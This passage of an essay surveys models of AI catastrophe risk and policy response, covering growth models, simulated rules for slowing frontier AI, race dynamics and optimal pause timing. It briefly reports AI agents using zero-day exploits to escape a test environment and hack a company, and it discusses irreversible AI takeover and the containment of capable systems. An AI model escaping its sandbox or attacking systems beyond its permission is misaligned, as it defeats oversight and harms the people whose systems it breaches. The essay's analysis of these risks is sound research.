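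Both results are now mainly of historical interest. Froolow notes that timing matters much less if a catastrophe could come soon, and Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. But the lesson about structure still holds, and making the policy response depend on time would be another such structural change.

Froolow left that change out, and says that neither model deals well with how governments will react, for instance by increasing or cutting funding for alignment research. On this point Froolow prefers Carlsmith's version because it leaves the reaction out of its structure, while the timed model makes specific claims about dates and could be "simple, compelling and wrong".

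The best argument for a single number is probably that readers can see every factor, replace any they disagree with, and multiply again. A response function adds a trigger, a strength and a lag, and the forecaster may get all three badly wrong while the output looks more scientific. A single number avoids errors in describing how society responds, but Carlsmith's 40 percent for the fifth premise still depends on a judgement about how quickly people notice and react. If that judgement is wrong, the total is wrong too.

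In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares raises a different objection to multiplying premises, arguing that the method makes catastrophe look like an unlikely outcome that requires many things to go wrong. One can just as well treat catastrophe as the default and list what has to go right. If catastrophe requires six premises to hold, at 80 percent each, its probability is 26 percent, but if survival requires six things to go right, also at 80 percent each, the probability of catastrophe is 74 percent.

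The two structures must give the same answer if the probabilities are right. But people tend to avoid extreme probabilities for individual steps, so whichever outcome has the longer list of requirements looks unlikely. This also affects estimates of society's response. A forecaster asked a single question might put the chance that society corrects the problem at 60 percent. If the forecaster instead gives 80 percent to each of five steps (noticing the danger, agreeing on it, passing a law in time, choosing measures that work and getting rivals to comply), the chance of success falls to 33 percent. Neither number is obviously better, so it makes sense for forecasters to try both structures and investigate any large gap.

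### Do these probabilities depend on the framework?

A more radical criticism is that even careful estimation cannot produce a stable number. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that the probability of an asteroid impact is stable because orbital data lead every reasonable model towards the same answer, while years of AI development without a catastrophe fit optimistic and pessimistic models equally well. Even a perfect reasoner's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe would therefore always depend on their starting assumptions.

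This is nearly right for danger that comes late. In the small model with a 50 percent risk over 36 months, the world gets through the first 18 months 93 percent of the time. A world that is certain to be safe always gets through them, so 18 quiet months are only weak evidence of safety, with a likelihood ratio of 1 to 0.93. But the essay's claim that a thousand safe years would make no difference goes too far. With a constant hazard of 0.01 a month, the chance of surviving a decade is 30 percent and the chance of surviving a thousand years is practically zero. A thousand safe years would therefore be strong evidence against any model except those that keep placing the danger in the future.

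The essay also argues that new evidence can make the frameworks' risk estimates diverge. Its example is an AI model that finds many zero-day exploits, meaning attacks on previously unknown security flaws. The estimated risk rises in one framework because the discovery shows that capability is outrunning control, but falls in the other because the discovery prompts regulators to act. This is a disagreement about the policy response function. The second framework assumes that such an event would trigger a response strong enough to outweigh the bad news, while the first assumes a weak response or none.

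That part of the disagreement can be tested without a catastrophe. An incident very close to the example happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents used zero-day exploits to break out of a test environment and hack the company Hugging Face. OpenAI then rewrote its safety rules, but in September Axios reported that the United States still had no mandatory national framework for AI companies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that binding rules have a 60 percent chance of following such an incident within a year under the optimistic framework and a 20 percent chance under the pessimistic one. A year without rules would then halve the odds in favour of the optimistic framework, so someone who began with equal confidence in both would lower the probability that it is right from one half to one third. A second incident followed by another year without rules would lower that probability to one fifth.

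The essay's other argument is that nobody can confirm a "permanent loss of humanity's potential" at any finite date, since recovery might always come later. This problem of definition is easier to fix. It affects Carlsmith's "permanently disempowers" but not Hubinger's estimate, which concerns human deaths within a decade.

Forecasters can learn from observing governments when they act and how fast, but not whether their measures would stop a system more capable than any that exists. Forecasters with different frameworks could still disagree about that after agreeing on everything else. Evidence can therefore narrow estimates of the response function's trigger and lag well before it narrows estimates of its maximum strength.

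## Growth models in which caution rises with wealth

The forecasters in the previous section judged how society would respond to danger. Economists can instead derive a response by asking how much consumption a rational society would give up for safety. The main model of this kind is in *Existential Risk and Growth*, by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (December 2025; first draft by Aschenbrenner, 2019). The model covers dangerous technology in general, and wealth drives the response. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose if civilisation ends, so they give up more consumption for safety.

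### The planner's choice

The December 2024 version assumes a single planner who decides for everyone. The level of technology, $A$, is also the most the world could consume. The planner lets the world consume a share $y$ of that and gives up the rest for safety, for instance by banning risky products or paying for pandemic monitoring. The hazard, now per year, is

$$\lambda = k\,A^{\alpha}\,y^{\beta}.$$

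For a given $y$, better technology is more dangerous, and $\alpha$ determines how much more. The effect of sacrificing consumption depends on $\beta$. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, as assumed here, the hazard would fall if the world held consumption constant and put all further growth into safety. If $\beta$ were not greater than $\alpha$, catastrophe would eventually be certain unless consumption shrank to nothing.

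The planner values consumption $C$ according to

$$u(C) = \frac{C^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the curvature, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If $\gamma$ is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm and every doubling of consumption is worth the same. If $\gamma$ is above 1, each doubling is worth less than the one before, and no amount of wealth can raise $u$ above $1/(\gamma-1)$.

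At each moment, the planner weighs the loss from consuming slightly less against the gain from a slightly lower hazard. While the world is poor the loss is larger, so the planner sacrifices nothing and the hazard rises with technology. Eventually the two become equal. From then on the planner gives up a growing share of consumption, and if $\gamma$ is above 1 the hazard falls. With technology growing at rate $g$, the hazard's long-run rate of decline is

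$$\frac{(\beta-\alpha)(\gamma-1)}{\beta+\gamma-1}\,g.$$

This rise and fall is the *existential risk Kuznets curve*, named after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

As a policy response function, the planner's rule removes a share $R = 1-y^{\beta}$ of the hazard. That share is zero up to a trigger and then rises towards 1. The assumptions that the response has no lag and a maximum strength of 100 percent are both generous.

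A simulation illustrates the curve, with technology growing at 2 percent a year, $\gamma$ at 1.5, $\alpha$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 2. The hazard is 0.1 percent a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and the world has roughly a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. After the peak, the hazard falls very slowly. By the formula above, its rate of decline approaches 0.4 percent a year, at which it takes about 170 years to halve. More than nine tenths of the cumulative hazard from today onwards therefore comes after the peak, even though the planner is giving up more than two thirds of potential consumption a century later.

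Long-run survival is possible only if $\gamma$ is above 1. If $\gamma$ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level and catastrophe is eventually certain. If $\gamma$ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to $1/t$, but catastrophe is still certain because the cumulative hazard grows without limit. Survival also requires continued growth. If technology stops improving, the hazard stops falling and catastrophe is again eventually certain.

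### Faster growth

In this model, faster growth raises the chance of survival because the world spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and the prospect of a richer future makes the planner more careful now. But the effect can be small. Jumping ten years ahead today would raise the simulated world's chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points.

The result is less clear for advancing hazard, which in the model depends on the speed of progress raised to a power $\zeta$. Without a policy response, faster progress lowers the total risk if $\zeta$ is below 1, raises it if $\zeta$ is above 1, and makes no difference if $\zeta$ is 1, as in Gan's formula. Once the planner is sacrificing consumption, the dividing line for a brief acceleration moves from 1 to $1+\beta/(\gamma-1)$, which is 5 with the simulation's values. But this shift relies on safety measures that protect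 against several experiments at once, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, rather than equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself.

According to the abstract of the December 2025 version, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business site, presents the paper as a case against slowing down. That goes further than the paper does. The 2024 version explicitly does not argue against regulating risky technologies, since growth lowers risk partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

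### When policy fails or comes late

The authors also give an example in which faster growth is fatal. Suppose that safety policy improves on a fixed timetable, whatever happens to technology, so that the hazard is

$$\lambda = (1+t)^{n}\,(1+t)^{-2}.$$

The first factor is technology and the second is policy. When $n$ is below 1, the cumulative hazard is $1/(1-n)$. The world survives with probability 37 percent with no growth ($n=0$) and 14 percent with $n=0.5$. Once $n$ reaches 1, survival is impossible. So the claim that growth makes the world safer depends on policy reacting to growth.

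A lag is a milder failure, in which the planner in the simulation chooses the right sacrifice for current technology but it takes effect $\tau$ years later. Because technology grows in the meantime, the hazard after the peak is always $e^{\alpha g\tau}$ times what it would have been $\tau$ years earlier without the lag. A ten-year lag lowers the chance of survival from 65 to about 58 percent, and a 25-year lag lowers it to about 47 percent. The ten-year lag lowers that chance by nearly ten times as much as the ten-year jump in technology raises it.

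The lag also limits how much growth can help. Doubling the growth rate roughly halves the time spent at each level of technology, but it also increases $e^{\alpha g\tau}$. Ignoring the extra caution that comes from expecting a richer future, the cumulative hazard is roughly proportional to $e^{\alpha g\tau}/g$, which is lowest when $g = 1/(\alpha\tau)$. With $\alpha=1$ and a ten-year lag, raising growth beyond about 10 percent a year increases the hazard. If AI raised growth to 30 percent a year, growth would exceed the safest rate for any lag longer than about three years. The optimistic result may therefore fail at the growth rates people expect from advanced AI, even if it holds at ordinary ones.

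### How much depends on curvature

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026; first posted in March 2025) uses the same formula for the value of consumption in a simpler problem. A planner can either do without transformative AI, in which case consumption grows at 1.75 percent a year, or accept a one-off risk of immediate extinction in return for much faster growth. The largest risk the planner would accept depends very strongly on $\gamma$. The middle two columns of the table give the paper's results for a discount rate of 3 percent a year.

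| Curvature $\gamma$ | Tolerated risk, 5% growth | Tolerated risk, 30% growth | 30% growth, lower starting consumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 40% | Any risk short of certainty | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 8.7% | 45% | 77% |
| 1.5 | 0.11% | 0.28% | 21% |
| 2 | 0.0005% | 0.001% | 6% |

(One passage in the paper misprints the 0.28 percent as 0.0028 percent.)

Increasing AI-driven growth from 5 to 30 percent raises the tolerated risk by 36 percentage points when $\gamma$ is 1, but by less than 0.2 points when $\gamma$ is 1.5. Growiec and Prettner consider a $\gamma$ of 1.5 realistic and conclude that a planner would build transformative AI only if it were almost completely safe.

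The recalculation in the last column suggests that this conclusion depends heavily on a second assumption, which is how far today's consumption exceeds the break-even level, where being alive is worth no more than being dead. The formula for $u$ sets that level at 1. Growiec and Prettner's published figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much. With $\gamma$ at 1.5, people would then already have 99.5 percent of the value that unlimited wealth could give them, so faster growth could add almost nothing. A year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner put today's consumption at about 9 times the break-even level, which makes a year of life worth about 4 years of consumption, roughly in line with the estimates they cite. Starting from their level, the tolerated risk at a $\gamma$ of 1.5 rises from 0.28 to 21 percent.

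Higher curvature still makes the planner more cautious in the last column, but the tolerated risk also depends on the assumption about consumption. The planner follows a step response, allowing AI when the risk is below the tolerated level and stopping it when the risk is above. With the same curvature, a planner who believed the risk was 10 percent would stop AI under Growiec and Prettner's assumption and allow it under Trammell and Aschenbrenner's.

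Growiec and Prettner's finding that a planner would sacrifice a lot of consumption for safety is more robust. With $\gamma$ at 1 and 30 percent growth, their planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. With the lower starting consumption, the figure is still about 70 percent.

### Shulman's criticism

No one sets policy for the whole world, as the planner in these models does. In a comment quoted in the forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), the researcher Carl Shulman objects that treating policy as a collective optimum means "assuming away approximately all of the problem". A planner acting for the whole world would build no nuclear arsenals and would have prepared for COVID-19 after the earlier coronavirus outbreaks. Real governments bear the burden of their own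 caution, while most of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations. They also fear conquest, and Shulman points out that this fear can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich the world becomes.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell have largely accepted the premise. In the same discussion, before anyone quoted Shulman there, Aschenbrenner agreed that society could well be far from the best level of safety spending. Trammell, who had supervised the work, suggested comparing the planner's choice with what separate countries would do. The 2024 version still has a single planner, but it lists the assumption of optimal policy as a caveat and calls for research on how policy goes wrong. It also cites a paper by Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley arguing that actual policy is far from optimal. Aschenbrenner and Trammell maintain that slowing technology lowers total risk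 only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth.

How bad the failure is depends on which part of Shulman's objection applies. If a government pays the full cost of its caution but counts only a quarter of the benefit, the long-run hazard with the simulation's values is about three times as high as under the planner. The hazard still falls as the world gets richer, and survival remains possible. If competition instead stops caution from rising with wealth at all, $y$ stays constant, the hazard grows with technology forever, and the chance of survival is zero. The nuclear example fits the second case better, since rich countries keep their arsenals.

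Race models support the same conclusion. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that when the market is large enough, firms race to build human-level AI even though reaching it has negative expected value for them. Growiec and Prettner add that a few company leaders, who are probably less averse to risk than most people, may make the decision for everyone. Society would then behave as if its curvature were lower than its members'.

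Spending also suggests that governments are not following the planner's rule. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that $\beta$ may be around 87 rather than 2, using Shulman and Thornley's estimate that spending 400 billion dollars on safety measures over a decade could cut existential risk by about a twentieth. At that value, giving up 1 percent of consumption would remove more than half the hazard, and the planner in the simulation would already be spending heavily. Toby Ord estimated that spending aimed specifically at existential risk was about 100 million dollars a year in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider his estimate much too low, partly because it leaves out the cost of regulation, but even a hundred times as much would have been well under a tenth of 1 percent of world consumption. The estimate of $\beta$ is uncertain, and Shulman is not a neutral source because the calculation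 tests his own criticism, but the gap is so wide that a moderate error wouldn't close it.

A forecaster can use these models to judge whether wealth strengthens or weakens the policy response, and how much danger a delay would add if the response came. Neither these models nor simulations of specific rules estimate the probability that it will come, and rules chosen for the worst case don't require that probability. Using the planner's 65 percent as a forecast would treat the response as certain.

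## Simulations of rules for slowing frontier AI

The planner in those growth models gives up consumption in general, but a government would have to order AI companies to do something specific. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four rules that the United States could impose:

- A temporary pause on making frontier models more capable. Companies could comply by using all their computing power ("compute") to serve customers.
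- Minimum compute shares, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies have to publish. That leaves 5 percent for capability research.
- A lag on the models that companies use to do AI research. They could use only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
- A cap on risk. Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government would forbid anything above, for example, a 1 percent existential risk per month.

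The group sees the pause as a stopgap and the cap as the best rule, provided the assessors are competent and can withstand pressure from companies.

Its worked example covers the takeoff, the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of leading to an irreversible AI takeover. The group thinks the United States could use a risk cap to lower that chance to around 40 percent and still stay ahead of China, which would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped.

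The example's figures are consistent only if the cap hardly slows the takeoff. Three companies averaging a risk of 1 percent a month add 0.03 to the cumulative hazard each month. After 17 months the hazard reaches 0.51, which corresponds to a 40 percent probability. If the cap stretched the takeoff to 30 months, the same average would give a 59 percent probability, and the companies would have to average about 0.6 percent a month to keep it at 40 percent.

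The group prefers a cap to minimum compute shares partly because fixed shares add most of their extra time while AI is still fairly weak. The group would rather have that time late in the takeoff, when moving fast is most dangerous and AI systems are good enough to help with safety research.

### Gan's model of the rules

Gan runs versions of all four proposals through one model. A lab divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability $F$, which rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff, and safety knowledge $S$, which lowers the hazard, grow according to

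$$\dot F = \phi(F)\sqrt{uK}, \qquad \dot S = \sigma\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sqrt{v/0.05}\right).$$

Here $K$ is total compute, which doubles every six months, and $u$ and $v$ are the shares that go to capability and safety research. The factor $\phi(F)$ rises tenfold over the takeoff because better models speed up research. At full speed the lab uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. The square roots represent diminishing returns. Moving all compute into safety research multiplies the safety share by 20 but the speed of learning by only 2.74.

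The important unknown is $\sigma$, the productivity of safety research. Gan infers it from the worked example by treating the risk cap as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual level and compute does not grow. For that pause to lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, each month of research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan calls this the fitted productivity. Because it depends on one group's judgement about a cap and on treating that cap as a pause, results "at the fitted productivity" are illustrations.

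### The rules as response shapes

Most of Gan's rules fix how the lab uses its compute, or which models it may use, regardless of the hazard. Under these rules, the productivity of safety research affects the risk but not the dates of development. A ceiling on the hazard instead limits the monthly danger, which can delay development.

Minimum shares of compute, which Gan calls compute floors, apply at a constant level from the first month. A pause takes full effect at once and ends on a fixed date. The lag has a stronger effect when capability has grown more in recent months, because that growth determines how far behind the permitted models are. It therefore acts mostly near the end of the takeoff.

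The ceiling turns out to be a saturating response. If the lab would otherwise run a hazard $\lambda_0$ above the ceiling $c$, it has to remove the share

$$R = 1-\frac{c}{\lambda_0} = \frac{\lambda_0-c}{(\lambda_0-c)+c},$$

which is the saturating formula with a maximum strength of 100 percent and a half-strength distance equal to the trigger. A lab may be unable to deliver that much, though. Slowing down removes only advancing hazard, which is half the total at full speed. If the holding hazard alone is above the ceiling, no speed is slow enough.

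Gan sets each rule to delay development by a year, except for a "safety floor", which moves compute from customers to safety research and does not slow development. The compute floors leave 7.7 percent of compute for capability research. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month in total, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. The figures in the table are for the probability of catastrophe, which is 75 percent at full speed.

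| Rule | Risk left at the fitted productivity (percent) | Change across ten versions of the safety technology (points) | Change if safety research achieves nothing (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute floors | 16.4 | Falls by 15 to 71 | Rises by 5.4 |
| Pause with safety work | 20.2 | Falls by 21 to 68 | Falls by 4.9 |
| Safety floor, no delay | 45.9 | Falls by 7 to 44 | None |
| Pause, all compute to customers | 62.7 | Falls by 6 to 17 | Falls by 3.6 |
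| Risk ceiling | 64.5 | From a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise | Takeoff never finishes |
| Lag on research models | 68.2 | From a 36-point fall to a 12-point rise | Rises by 16.8 |

The ten versions differ in how productive safety research is, whether that research improves as models or compute grow, and how much early safety knowledge still applies to stronger models. In one version, safety research also makes AI more capable, and in two, the danger continues after the takeoff. Gan retunes the rules for each version to keep the delay at a year.

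### Why the ceiling leaves so much risk

At the fitted productivity, the ceiling on monthly danger leaves four times as much risk as the compute floors, which ignore danger. The ceiling limits the danger in each month, but a lab that complies by going slowly spends more months at the ceiling. The full-speed path reaches the ceiling at month 13.1, with a cumulative hazard of about 0.20. The lab then spends nearly 17 months there, which adds 0.83. The total of about 1.03 corresponds to a roughly 64 percent probability of catastrophe.

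If safety research is half as productive as the fitted value, meeting the same ceiling takes 25 months of delay instead of 12, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 81.6 percent. If it is a quarter as productive, the delay is 52 months and the probability is 95 percent.

Those two probabilities assume that the danger is rescaled in each case, as Gan does, so that the risk at full speed stays at 75 percent. If the models instead stay equally dangerous and only the research gets worse, then at half productivity the risk is 93.5 percent at full speed and 88.1 percent with the ceiling, which adds 33 months of delay. It is therefore uncertain whether the ceiling raises or lowers risk when research is weak, but under both assumptions the delay is far longer than the year that China's catch-up time allows.

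Compute floors involve much more safety research than the cap, so the comparison is weaker evidence against the cap than it seems. The floors put a quarter of all compute into safety from the first month. Gan's cap never takes compute from customers, and it moves compute from capabilities to safety only once the hazard reaches the cap. The amount of safety research matters a great deal, since the safety floor lowers the risk by 29 points without any delay. A real cap might also lead companies to use safer but less efficient designs, or to withdraw a model they catch misbehaving. The AI Futures Project relies on such effects, but Gan's model does not include them.

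The ceiling's result also depends heavily on the assumed productivity of safety research. Raising that productivity by half increases the ceiling's benefit from 10.5 points to 60.1. Halving it, with the ceiling loosened to fit within a year, makes the ceiling raise risk by 20.8 points. The benefit of compute floors varies less over the same range of productivity, from 34.7 to 68.1 points. The ceiling is the best of the six rules in two of the ten versions, where safety research becomes more productive with better models or more compute. A forecaster who simulated a risk cap at only one assumed productivity could therefore find either a large benefit or a large harm.

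### When only the slowdown is left

Setting the productivity of safety research to zero isolates the effect of slowing down. In that case, compute floors lengthen the takeoff from 18 to 30 months, and the extra holding hazard raises the risk by 5.4 points.

The lag causes a larger rise, 16.8 points, for the same one-year delay. It slows development most where capability has recently grown fastest, so the extra months come late, when the most dangerous models are already running. If safety research works poorly, the late slowdown that the AI Futures Project wants comes at the worst time.

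Under the ceiling, a lab that learns nothing keeps slowing as the holding hazard approaches the cap, and never completes the takeoff. The hazard then stays permanently at 0.0492 a month. The chance of surviving five years at that level is about 5 percent.

With a slower, 36-month takeoff, Gan finds smaller effects in the same direction. The floors raise the risk by 1.7 points, and the lag raises it by 14.5 points.

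### Learning first

The best results come from a policy in which the lab puts all its compute into safety research for a year, then follows the original full-speed development path a year late. None of the original proposals includes this policy.

Compute quadruples during the year of learning, so the lab can repeat the original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. The other seven eighths go to safety research. At the fitted productivity, the probability of catastrophe is 2 percent and the hazard never exceeds the ceiling. The policy still stays within the ceiling and meets the one-year deadline with productivity as low as 69 percent of the fitted value, though the probability of catastrophe at that level is 8 percent.

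No policy could do much better at keeping both promises. Without any safety knowledge, the final model has a holding hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. The lab therefore needs

$$S \ge \ln\frac{2.82}{0.0492} \approx 4.05,$$

or about 5.8 halvings of the hazard. With all compute in safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, so the lab has to learn for at least 17.2 months. It has 30, the original 18 plus the year of delay. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as the fitted value, even 30 months of nothing but safety research would be too short. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan's results leave the question open.

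Learning first and the slow-moving ceiling keep to the same risk cap with the same one-year delay, but the probability of catastrophe is 2 percent under learning first and 64.5 percent under the slow-moving ceiling. The level of a risk cap is therefore little help in estimating the probability of catastrophe. Even combined with the one-year deadline, the cap guarantees only that this probability is no higher than about 77 percent.

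Customers get nothing for 30 months under this policy. Over five years they lose only 13 percent of the value of the lab's services, because normal service resumes after the takeoff. In another variant, the lab learns for 7.5 months and keeps serving customers during development. Customers then lose 4.1 percent of the value, and 8 percent risk remains at the fitted productivity. In both cases, the model has compute doubling every six months regardless of the policy. The policy depends on that growth, but investors might not keep paying for new data centres at a company with no sales.

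The policy's success also depends on early safety knowledge still protecting much stronger models later. If half of that knowledge is lost as capability rises, productivity must be slightly higher than the fitted value for the policy to achieve both promised results.

### What a late start costs

With three quarters of the full-speed hazard in Gan's scenario packed into the last three months, early learning is cheap and late learning expensive. Let $A$ be the cumulative hazard still ahead, $w$ the holding hazard of the current model, and $g$ the safety knowledge that the lab gains per month of pause. If the lab resumes its old path after a pause of $n$ months, the cumulative hazard changes by

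$$\Delta H = -\frac{1-e^{-gn}}{g}\,(gA-w).$$

Each month of a pause reduces all the danger still to come by $gA$, because of what is learned in that month, but adds the danger $w$ of staying with the current model. For a pause that moves capability compute into safety research, $gA$ is 0.26 at the start of the takeoff and $w$ is only 0.002. By month 15, $gA$ has fallen to 0.19 and $w$ has risen to 0.05. They are equal at month 16.7, after which pausing does more harm than good.

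| Start of a 12-month pause with safety work | Probability of catastrophe (percent) |
| --- | --- |
| Month 0 | 15 |
| Month 6 | 19 |
| Month 12 | 31 |
| Month 15 | 50 |
| Month 16.7 | 75 |

(These figures come from the formula. The 20.2 percent for a pause with safety work in the earlier table is for a lab that starts its pause at month 1.5 and then races through the rest with its extra compute.)

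Waiting a full year loses 16 points, the next three months lose another 19, and the seven weeks after that lose another 25. In Gan's simulations, the rule can start on any date and the lab obeys at once. No legislature has to notice the danger or agree on a bill. A response function has to include those steps, and judging by the table, an error of a few months in their timing could matter more than the choice between most of the rules.

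The case for waiting is that safety research may become more productive once stronger models exist, which Gan also tests. If that productivity triples over the takeoff, the best time to start the pause is still the beginning. If half of the early knowledge is also lost, the best start moves to month 9.2, where the pause leaves a risk of 27 percent instead of 30. Even under these assumptions, which were chosen to favour waiting, starting immediately raises the risk by only about 3 points, far less than starting too late does in the basic version.

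A ceiling can push the start date even later. Under the same two assumptions, with a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 stay within the ceiling. If the pause starts earlier, too little of the knowledge remains to protect the final models.

### Compute left unused during a pause

In Gan's model, an early pause slightly lowers the risk even when safety research achieves nothing. Compute keeps growing while the lab waits, so the lab moves through the later, more dangerous levels faster once it resumes. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.03 of holding hazard during the wait but reduces the hazard afterwards by 0.20, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The same pause at month 15 raises the probability by 7.7 points.

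Most people who worry about unused compute fear the opposite, that this "overhang" will let development leap ahead when the pause ends. The AI Futures Project compares compute that piles up under an international agreement to "dry tinder", and its *AI 2040* plan therefore includes a mutual threat to destroy compute.

Gan's result depends on the advancing hazard being proportional to speed, which is equivalent to setting Trammell and Aschenbrenner's exponent for speed to 1. With an exponent of 2 and the full-speed risk still at 75 percent, the pause at the start would raise the risk by almost 3 percentage points instead of lowering it by nearly 5. The pause begins to raise the risk at an exponent of about 1.6. Nobody knows the true value, so simulations can't establish whether an overhang is dangerous or slightly helpful. Either effect is small compared with the 60-point reduction in risk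 from a pause when safety research works.

### Adding a rival

All the results so far leave out other countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a follower that starts six months behind the leader and never slows down. Most of its early progress comes from copying the leader. Copying gets harder as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely. Its safety research is half as productive as the leader's.

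In the next table, the first three columns assume that all danger ends when one country completes the takeoff, perhaps because its AI can defend against the other's. The last column assumes that both countries complete the takeoff. The compute floors here leave 5 percent of compute for capability research.

| The leader's rule | Global risk (percent) | From the leader's AI | From the follower's AI | Global risk if both finish |
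| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80 | 67 | 13 | 99 |
| 12-month pause with safety work | 29 | 19 | 10 | 94 |
| Compute floors | 41 | 11 | 31 | 86 |
| Safety floor | 57 | 41 | 16 | 99 |
| Lag on research models | 87 | 51 | 36 | 97 |
| Risk ceiling | 97 | 49 | 47 | 99 |

When the simulation leaves out the follower, the ceiling lowers the leader's risk from 75 to 65 percent and the lag lowers it to 68 percent. When the follower is included and races, the ceiling raises global risk from 80 to 97 percent and the lag raises it to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader late, when its models are already dangerous, which gives the follower time to almost catch up. The world then has two very capable and poorly protected frontiers instead of one. A forecaster who considers only American companies can therefore be wrong about whether an American rule raises or lowers risk.

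How much any of these rules helps depends on what happens after the first country finishes its takeoff. If the second country also has to complete its takeoff, the best rule in the table leaves 86 percent, and the pause that looked effective leaves 94 percent. Gan assumes, rather than derives, that the first finisher ends the danger. Gan also assumes that the follower won't slow down, but the AI Futures Project thinks China might copy American restraint because it also wants AI development to be safe.

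If both countries pause for 24 months, the risk falls to 7 percent, but it returns to 79 percent if both takeoffs then run to completion. Growing compute also weakens such an agreement over time. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly restarted on the first day, but only 5.7 months after two years of compliance, because it would restart with far more compute. As that time shrinks, deterring a secret restart takes more monitoring. In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after month 18.9.

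That date depends on invented payoffs. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. The pause in *AI 2040* is supposed to last five years, so a forecaster who assumes such a pause needs a reason to think monitoring will be cheap or the agreement will tighten over time.

### Bostrom's optimal timing

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) also recommends a pause, but a brief one that comes after moving quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and before deploying it fully.

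Much of Bostrom's disagreement with Gan comes from his goal, which is to give people alive today the longest and best lives, leaving out future generations. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would end ageing, raising remaining life expectancy from about 40 years to 1,400. On those numbers, launching immediately is better than never launching as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97 percent.

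Waiting makes sense when safety is improving faster than people are dying. Write $\mu_0$ for the yearly death rate now (1/40), $\mu_1$ for the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and $r$ for the yearly rate at which safety work lowers the risk. Without discounting, these assumptions imply launching once the risk has fallen to

$$P^* = \frac{\mu_0-\mu_1}{\mu_0+r}.$$

With no safety progress, this is the same 97 percent as before. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent. The best wait is 8 months if safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, 2.6 years if it removes half, and 1.3 years if it removes 90 percent. The wait is longest when safety progress is moderate, because slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify a long wait and fast progress soon removes most of it.

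The two papers disagree less than their advice suggests. At Gan's fitted productivity, a year of safety work removes 64 percent of later hazard. If safety work kept up that pace, waiting would also be best under Bostrom's criterion until the risk fell to about 2 percent, roughly the risk that remains under a policy of learning first. At a quarter of that productivity, waiting would be best only until the risk fell to about 9 percent.

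They differ more on when the learning happens. In Bostrom's fuller model, safety research makes moderate progress until AGI exists, then speeds up sharply for some weeks or months because researchers can study the real system. It remains fast for about another year before slowing. For many settings, the best pause therefore starts once AGI is available and lasts from a few months to a few years. For some settings, it is even worth speeding up AI development beforehand to reach that period sooner.

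In Gan's calculations, a tripling of productivity justifies a later pause only if early knowledge also fades. Bostrom's burst of progress could be much larger than a tripling, but nobody has seen it happen. Bostrom also treats catastrophe mostly as a risk of the launch, so a finished system that the lab hasn't yet deployed is fairly safe to study. In Gan's model, such a system is already running, and by the end of the takeoff its holding hazard is about 0.6 a month at full speed. Waiting one month with it would carry about a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if the lab learned little in that time. The choice between an early and a late pause probably depends more on whether a lab can keep a very capable AI contained while studying it than on anything else in the two papers.

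Bostrom also considers a launch rule based on test results instead of a date. The lab runs a safety test each time its work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Under the best policy, the lab launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. Such tests are good at identifying very dangerous systems but poor at telling moderately dangerous ones apart, since a system with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent of the time and one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent of the time. Bostrom points out that the tests' value also depends on whether the people in charge are willing to delay a launch when the results are bad.

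## Overshoot and oscillation when the response arrives late

Gan's simulated rules stay the same once they start. Real governments are more likely to keep adjusting, tightening rules when AI looks dangerous and loosening them when it looks safe. Their information is always some months old. In the small model, a lag did harm only by letting danger through before the response began. When the response keeps adjusting, a lag can also make the rules too strict and then too loose.

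Modellers usually study this with *system dynamics*, which Jay Forrester founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *SDGym* (2023) gives the basic vocabulary. A *stock* is something that accumulates, such as AI capability, and a *flow* is the rate at which a stock changes, such as research progress. A *feedback loop* is a chain of causes that leads back to its start. A loop can be reinforcing, as when better AI speeds up AI research, or balancing, as when danger leads to rules that reduce it. If a balancing loop has a lag, it makes corrections based on an earlier level of the stock.

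### The simplest late correction

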